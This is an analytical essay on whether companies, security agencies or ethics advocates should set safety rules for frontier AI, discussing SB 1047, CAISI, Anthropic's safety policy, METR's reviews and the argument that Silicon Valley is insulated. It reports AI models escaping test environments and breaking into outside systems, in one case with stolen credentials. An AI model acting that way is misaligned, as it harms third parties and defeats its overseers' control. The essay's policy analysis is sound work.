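# Who Should Set the Safety Rules for Frontier AI: Security Agencies, Technology Companies or Ethics Advocates

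## What governing frontier AI involves, and who does it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, or plan and carry out a series of steps on a computer. Most of the American developers are based in or near Silicon Valley, and they largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Americans disagree about whether that should continue. Some would let the companies keep setting the rules because they think nobody else knows the technology as well. Others want the government to take over, particularly the agencies that already handle intelligence, defence and cybersecurity. A third group wants ethics researchers, campaigners and the public to have a say, which they now lack.

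*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "frontier" to systems whose capabilities are "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary model today. Anyone who writes a rule for frontier models must therefore define which models it covers and keep that definition up to date. Lawmakers have tended to use the computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate this before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

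Computing power is also the main reason so few companies develop frontier models. To train one, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then needs more to serve its customers. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That sum would pay for much more than one model, but it gives an idea of what a newcomer would have to raise. In the same month President Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary safety accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, whose main business is selling the chips.

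These companies' decisions can hurt people who never dealt with them. As Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. The owners of the systems Anthropic's models entered were third parties, and harm to third parties is the usual reason for having safety rules.

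### What a safety rule looks like

A safety rule is a requirement, binding or voluntary, on how a developer builds, tests, releases or uses a model. For a rule about cyberattacks, a tester gives the model tasks that an attacker would want done, such as finding an unknown flaw in software and writing code to exploit it, and records how many the model completes. To interpret the score, somebody has to set a threshold, a level of skill above which the model is too dangerous to release as it stands. The threshold only has an effect if there is a consequence for crossing it.

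California came close to enacting such a rule in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause or enable "critical harm". A cyberattack met that definition if it hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those that broke the law. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

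A statutory threshold of $500 million in damage is hard to test for because no laboratory exercise yields a damage estimate. The developer would have had to infer from the model's score on set tasks what a real attacker might do with it, and two honest experts could reach different answers. Much of the argument about who should govern frontier AI is about who gets to make that kind of judgment.

The federal government also has a test and a threshold, but meeting the threshold has a much weaker consequence. Under *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order from June, models with advanced enough cyber skills count as "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model can then choose whether to let the government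 examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

### Four powers

Governing a frontier AI model takes four powers: writing the safety standard, testing the model against it, stopping a model that fails, and assigning responsibility for harm. Different bodies can hold these powers, although people who ask who should regulate AI often have a single body in mind.

SB 1047 would have divided these tasks among several parties. Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, following guidance and regulations from a state agency, and assessed its own model. An outside auditor would have checked that the developer was complying with the law. The developer would have had to hold back a dangerous model, and the Attorney General could have gone to court if it didn't. Liability for damage would have been civil. In the same period, four US senators (Mitt Romney, Jack Reed,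 Jerry Moran and Angus King) proposed a federal oversight body that would license models after testing them for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, but they named no penalty for ignoring it. OpenAI's own 2023 plan kept nearly all of this work inside the company. The exceptions were some outside testers and a board, shared with Microsoft, that had a part in deployment decisions. Narayanan and colleagues compared five such plans and found that all but OpenAI's gave most of the oversight to government.

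ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and prescribes national standards. Few people object to one agency both writing the standards and running the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) does object to the June order, under which the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The two cases differ mainly in what is published. A university engineer can look at a crash test and point out that the wall was in the wrong place, but only a small circle of people can check a classified benchmark in that way, so the case for splitting the powers is much stronger when the benchmark is classified.

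### Three candidates

Government is the broadest of the candidates, since it includes legislatures, courts, civilian regulators and security agencies. A civilian regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission normally proposes a rule in public, takes comments and defends the result in court. A security agency such as the NSA works against foreign adversaries and keeps most of what it knows secret, often with good reason. Few civilian offices can match its skill in cyberattack and cyberdefence, but it has much less practice at explaining its decisions to the people they affect.

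The second candidate is the companies, meaning the executives and boards who can approve or cancel a release. This group also includes company safety staff. They may share all of an outside critic's worries, and they know the models far better, but they work for the firm, which can overrule them. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave an important role to its Superalignment team, whose job was to keep very advanced AI in line with human intentions. The company has since disbanded the team.

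Ethics advocates are researchers, campaigners and civil-society groups who press for limits on AI but hold neither public office nor a company's power to decide. Their priorities differ. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a 2023 plan from the AI Now Institute and two allied groups, focuses on consumer protection, discrimination and competition law. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) focuses more on engineered diseases and swarms of armed drones. Both call for binding law, and the Center for AI Policy objects that when companies are in control, "Nobody else has a veto." The wider public also belongs in this group, though it didn't elect the advocates and can want different things from them.

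### Five tests for a rule-maker

A rule-maker has to understand what a model can do, which takes skilled staff and access to the model itself. Developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains, because testers learn little from a model's refusal to write an attack about whether it could write one. Four of the five plans that Narayanan and colleagues compared rely on government having enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards, and would fail as written without it.

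Whoever judges a model should also not profit from its release or lose a client by failing it. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose government contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from working for the developers. This independence can be hard to combine with expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have been paid, often in shares, by the companies that make them.

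Accountability means a duty to explain decisions to people who can overrule, punish or remove the decision-maker. A chief executive answers to a board, an agency head to the president, and a campaigner to donors. It matters whether the people who would suffer from a bad decision can also hold the decision-maker to account, directly or indirectly.

A rule-maker also needs the power to enforce, which the September accord lacks. Its signatories accepted internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. These commitments are serious on paper, and the president called the accord "morally binding". But it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino pointed out, so a company that dropped the outside auditor next year would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

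Finally, governing frontier AI involves openness, meaning that outsiders can see the rules and the results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the administration had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because if they leaked, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But that hardly justifies withholding which companies have agreed to take part, or what happens when a model does badly.

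### Federal policy since 2023

The Biden administration began in July 2023 by persuading the leading companies to sign a voluntary pledge to reduce AI's risks. In October, Biden issued an executive order that directed federal agencies to develop rules. The order also imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The administration set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release.

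Even Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, criticized the agreements. He told GZERO Media (2024) that the public did not know how much access the government was getting or whether it could ask for a delay, and that such private deals were no way to make law. In the same article, the economist Brian Albrecht called the companies' willingness to agree "a very standard response to expected regulation". Both remarks concern the same gap, that no federal official could forbid a release even with the 2023 order in force. The Center for AI Policy had complained of this that May.

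President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 3 June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said regulation had too often come "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, interpreted the new name as a shift from public accountability and long-term risk to speed and international competition.

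Carvao was right about the stated purpose, but the testing continued. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it also assesses foreign models. It is not a regulator. Its agreements are voluntary, and it has no authority to block anything.

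CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

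### Who holds each power in December 2026

The companies write most of the standards. Under the September accord they are to meet regularly and agree on best practice, and they may soon do so through a formal self-regulatory body if Jay Clayton allows it, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton is Director of National Intelligence and heads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new coordinating body for AI. The NSA director sets the classified cyber threshold, and a few states have their own laws, including California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed. Testing involves the most parties: the developers' own staff, outside evaluators whom the developers choose, CAISI and the NSA. The federal testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The company that built a model decides whether to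 stop it, since the June order expressly authorises no licence or permit for a release. Courts decide responsibility for harm after the fact, mostly under general law. The June order directs federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it adds no liability for the company whose model they used.

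## Leaving the rules to the companies

Self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, is roughly what the United States has now. Its defenders don't have to appeal to habit, though. They can offer an argument:

1. The company that builds a frontier model understands it better than any outsider does.
2. The dangers change within months, and a company can change its own rules within days.
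3. A careless company stands to lose staff, customers and investors, so it has selfish reasons to be careful.
4. Where the law is absent, or varies from state to state, only the companies can act at once.
5. Therefore the companies should set the safety rules, at least until somebody else can do it better.

The claim that companies know their own systems best is the hardest to dispute. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished an automated system that attacks the company's own safeguards against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the goal was to find at least as many weaknesses as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them, and Anthropic reported meeting it almost three months early. An outside laboratory would struggle to run anything similar without the company's help. But knowing a system well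 doesn't make a company the right judge of it. Cities send health inspectors to restaurants even though the restaurants know better what is in their fridges.

Companies can move faster than legislatures, but a company that can tighten a safety rule within days can also loosen it within days. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Anthropic put five versions of its main safety policy into force between late February and early July 2026. Federal legislation has meanwhile largely stalled, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

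Reputation is a less obvious incentive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other firms nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top", and there is some evidence for it. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

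However, recruits and customers can only reward what they can see, so a firm doesn't lose reputation by doing a poor job on a test that outsiders don't know about. A company also influences its rivals most when it is in the lead, which speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate.

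The best thing about self-regulation may be that companies can act before legislators do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of European law back to the companies' own frameworks. Legislators could borrow from rules that companies had already tried, which is usually better than starting from nothing. This is a good reason to let companies write the first draft, though it doesn't settle who should make the final decision.

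### How a company safety policy works

A company safety policy sets requirements that the company must meet before releasing a model, based on what the model can do. Anthropic's rules on biological weapons are a good example because the company has worked them out in more detail than most.

Staff start with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

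The companies then test the model, which is difficult. Claude models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a good score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could produce anything in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models also exist.

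If a model crosses the threshold, or if staff can't rule out that it has, the company has to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a set it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). Separate programs called classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes, with exemptions for users the company trusts. Anthropic also rewards anyone who reports a way round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

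Finally, somebody decides whether to release the model. Under its original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Since February 2026 it has relied more on written arguments that the risks are acceptable, which it publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight claims about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

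A document of this kind is more like a legal brief than a test score, so it needs an independent judge. Anthropic currently judges its own arguments, but it accepts this need and wrote in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Who can change the policy

Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of compliance, made the final decisions on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They also proposed policy changes, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board could therefore overrule management, but nobody outside the company could.

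A company that sets its own safety rules is free to change the requirements it has to meet, as two small changes by Anthropic show. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. In 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic (2026) lists them in its public log, which is to its credit.

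Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had not produced clear enough answers to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's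 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", although it promised to do more if it was confident that its competitors were doing the same. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless.

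The old policy had some value. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers. The company has also since made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that is much less useful to outsiders than a promise to pause, which they could plan around. A promise also matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew this one before that situation arose, explaining that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

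### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is Anthropic's most unusual internal check. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and they elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). If they thought management was reckless, they could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief them regularly.

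None of these powers lets the trustees stop a release themselves. They have to work through the board, which is slow when a model could go on sale next week. But they can make a chief executive consider the next board election before taking a risk the trustees would hate.

How long the trust keeps this influence depends on who can change its terms. Its power has no end date, but Fortune noted that it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company has since sold shares to the public, and its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except that board majority. If the 2023 rule still applies and the founders' votes count towards it, outside investors could not weaken the trust without the founders' support, but the founders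 could weaken it if enough investors joined them. The trust would then protect much better against impatient shareholders than against founders who had changed their minds.

### Holding back in 2026

Companies sometimes restrict access to their models when no law requires it. On 9 November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

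The company split the release because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A bank's security team and a thief both want a model that finds flaws in the bank's software. Restricting the more permissive version is a reasonable answer, and a legislature would have struggled to devise one in time. But it also means that a private company decides which hospitals and banks get the better tool, and applicants it rejects have no public body to appeal to.

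Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which held up some launches.

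Outsiders have trouble judging such an announcement. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Nobody in the discussion identified a way to check from outside.

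Even if the delay is exactly what Amodei says it is, it may not postpone dangerous capabilities for long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were five times higher, the delay would postpone them by about two weeks at most.

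The number is so small partly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the models they already have, then use what they learn when pretraining starts. A recurring delay has a larger effect, and Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models. According to Lifland, keeping this up throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on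 with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may give up a large part of its lead while the rest of the world gains only a few days. This imbalance is the main problem with relying on one company's restraint. The delay may well produce a safer Claude, which is worthwhile, but it does very little for anyone who needs more time to prepare for what the whole industry is about to build.

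### Outside assessors inside the companies

If outsiders can't check a company's claims, the company could give some of them access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The White House accord of that month includes similar steps. Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

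Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. In October it gave such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

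METR's access to Anthropic has not stopped it from criticizing the company. In October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called Anthropic's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

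If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, it becomes less safe as it improves, and the companies are working hard to improve their models. This ought to worry people who find the low estimate reassuring. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

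These reviews are the best evidence that self-regulation can produce honest criticism. Anthropic gave METR access, and METR published findings that the company's own reports had missed or played down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for what it saw.

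METR also has much less power than a bank supervisor, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only write a report, and it is inside Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there.

### Employees as a check

A company's staff see more of its work than outsiders do, and many of them are worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

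OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The latter point is important because a policy that governs only releases would not cover a model that escapes from a test, or one that the company uses to build its successor.

Employees can act as a check only if they can speak without losing their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

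The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their joint letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

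The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Any company that lets assessors in needs some rules about what staff may tell them, and OpenAI may have enforced sensible ones. But OpenAI ran the investigation and reached the verdict itself. A colleague who now has something awkward to tell METR has to guess whether doing so would break rules that nobody outside the company has set. Anthropic has a written policy against retaliation, with channels for reporting breaches of its safety rules, which should help, but that policy is also internal.

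### Self-regulation on the five tests

The companies score high on understanding because they have the models, the training records and much of the talent. The biology results are ambiguous more because the science is immature than because of any lack of access.

Leaving the rules to the companies earns a middling score for openness. Anthropic publishes its policy, a log of changes to it and long risk reports, which is more than the federal government has published about its own testing framework. But the companies choose what to publish, and they redact some of the most important evidence.

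Companies score low on independence because they make money by selling the models they judge. Outside reviewers and trustees who own no stock reduce this conflict of interest, but they don't make the final decision about a release.

Companies also score low on accountability, because the directors, shareholders and trustees who can punish a bad decision are seldom the people it hurts. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, and the other people whose computers the next swarm might enter have no say either. They can complain, or go to court after the harm has happened.

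Self-regulation can score well on enforcement within a careful company, but it scores close to zero for the industry as a whole. A chief executive can halt a training run in an afternoon, faster than any agency or judge. Nobody outside the company can force the chief executive to do so, though, and the order applies only to that company. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects is enough to put the public at risk.

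## The argument that Silicon Valley is insulated from the country

Amodei's worry about self-regulation is that one company might defect. Many of the industry's critics have a different worry, which would remain even if every company kept every promise. They think the people making the promises live too far from everyone else, in money and outlook as well as in miles, to decide how much risk the country should run. Their argument goes roughly like this:

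1. A few people who live in the same area, do similar work and have similar wealth decide how to build and release frontier AI.
2. They judge risk, speed and fair shares differently from the rest of the country.
3. The rest of the country bears the results of their decisions and cannot remove them.
4. Nobody should have to live, on matters this serious, under the decisions of people who neither share the results nor answer for them.
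5. Therefore the country should not leave the safety rules to them.

Premise 1 is close to established fact. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI, the San Francisco journalist Jasmine Sun says that companies offer some researchers pay packages of $100 million because so few people can do the work. In a group that small, one person's unusual beliefs can matter a great deal. By Sun's account, the AI laboratory DeepMind was running out of money early on when the investor Luke Nosek backed it simply because he believed that human-level AI was possible, an idea most other investors thought was crazy. The premise exaggerates a little, since DeepMind has its headquarters in London and rival executives disagree in public about how dangerous their products are, but the group is still small and atypical.

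### Three kinds of insulation

"Insulated" can mean three things here, and people who use the word often switch between them. Decision-makers may not know how other people live or what they want (insulation of knowledge). They may not gain and lose along with everybody else (insulation of interests). Or the people who live with a decision may be unable to overrule, punish or remove whoever made it (insulation of accountability).

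Knowing how people live is different from sharing their interests or being accountable to them. A founder who grew up in a mill town may know what a layoff does to a family and still own shares that rise when layoffs come. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a *New York Times* essay, gives the example of the payments company Block, which laid off nearly half its staff in March, and its share price jumped 25% in after-hours trading. A mayor, on the other hand, may be rich and badly out of touch, but the town can vote her out.

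Premise 2 is mostly about knowledge. People who don't know how others live will tend to misjudge what those others would accept. Premises 3 and 4 are about interests and accountability. The argument doesn't need premise 2, because its conclusion follows from the other three. Critics probably lead with premise 2 because it gives people a reason to object to the lack of accountability. Few would object to an unaccountable decision-maker who always chose what they would have chosen themselves.

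Engineers at a frontier AI company may escape the worst of mass unemployment, but an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Even so, their interests on extinction risk differ from the public's, because they stand to gain more than most people if the technology succeeds. A risk can therefore be worth taking for them but not for everyone else.

Suppose that everyone would lose 100 units of whatever they care about in a disaster, while success would bring an ordinary worker 10 units and an employee with shares 100. Someone who weighs expected gains against expected losses will accept the gamble if the probability of disaster is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. The worker should refuse any chance of disaster above about 9%, while the employee should accept anything below 50%. The numbers are invented, and plenty of people don't reason this way. But Sun told 80,000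 Hours that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is not an uncommon estimate among researchers at the leading companies. At 10%, the employee would go ahead and the worker would refuse, even though they agree about the danger and neither is careless.

### Who makes the argument

Sun has probably done the most to document the argument from inside San Francisco. She asked researchers at frontier companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. She opens her essay by saying that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed".

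This is odd evidence that these researchers are insulated from knowledge of the harm, because they have thought about it more than most people have. Sun found that they carry on for other reasons. Many believe that AI will end disease and make goods cheap. Many also believe that somebody else will build it if they don't, so they might as well help make it safer and secure their own share of the money. As Sun points out, most people can't protect themselves by getting a job at OpenAI, so her interviews mainly show that the researchers' interests differ from those of most people.

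Sun's best example of Silicon Valley's ignorance concerns what happens if AI turns out well. Many AI researchers look forward to a life of leisure on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whose presentation Sun attended in February, has found that American voters dislike a universal basic income but are open to a federal jobs guarantee. Shor was speaking at a fund-raiser for a campaign on AI and jobs, so his choice of slides may not have been neutral. It is still plausible that people who have absorbing work and a lot of money underestimate how much others want a job.

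Sun interviewed people she knew or could reach, off the record. That is a good way to learn what insiders say in private (she writes that they became optimists once she turned on the microphone), but it can't show how many of them hold those views.

*AI populism's warning shots* (2026), from Sun's newsletter jasmi.news, defines AI populism as the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". A populist may accept that ChatGPT is useful, or that driverless taxis are somewhat safer, and still oppose them. Sun attributes this opposition to a lack of accountability. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no way to influence one, so they use whatever leverage they can find, such as a planning meeting about a data center. She contrasts this with twentieth-century factories, where union leaders bargained over new machines. Most white-collar workers today have no union to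 do that.

The argument has versions on the left and the right. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests that hostility to AI has become part of the debate about inequality, because a tiny group of very rich people are making the big decisions. *The AI Alignment That Can Save Us* (Blank, 2026) calls for political action to reduce the imbalance between AI moguls and everyone else. On the right, Sun met social conservatives who fear that AI companions will replace human relationships, and defenders of states' rights who don't want federal law to override their own. These groups agree that outsiders have no say, but they would make very different decisions if they had one. Sun also thinks that some politicians use AI to justify whatever they already wanted.

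Much of this complaint predates frontier AI. According to The Atlantic (2024), Mark Zuckerberg adopted the mantra "Company over country" in Facebook's early days.

Alexander Karp makes a version of this argument that leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. He runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley was built on military research but lost interest in the nation that had paid for it, and that its best engineers turned to photo-sharing apps and advertising systems. One of their examples is the 2018 revolt by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse. Karp and Zamiska think engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible.

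Populists and Karp agree on little except that the engineers are detached. The populists think engineers are too willing to build dangerous things, whereas Karp thinks they are too squeamish about building weapons. The Maven example is also weaker than it looks. Many Americans outside California have doubts about military AI too, so an engineer who refuses to work for the Pentagon may not be detached from the country.

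Karp's remedy also wouldn't make Silicon Valley more accountable to the rest of the country. If every engineer in Palo Alto took up defence work out of patriotism, a truck driver in Minnesota would have no more power over them than before. The remedy would also bring Palantir more business. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to want support for it from somebody with less to gain.

### Do insiders judge differently from the country?

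The best direct comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

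| View in 2024 | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
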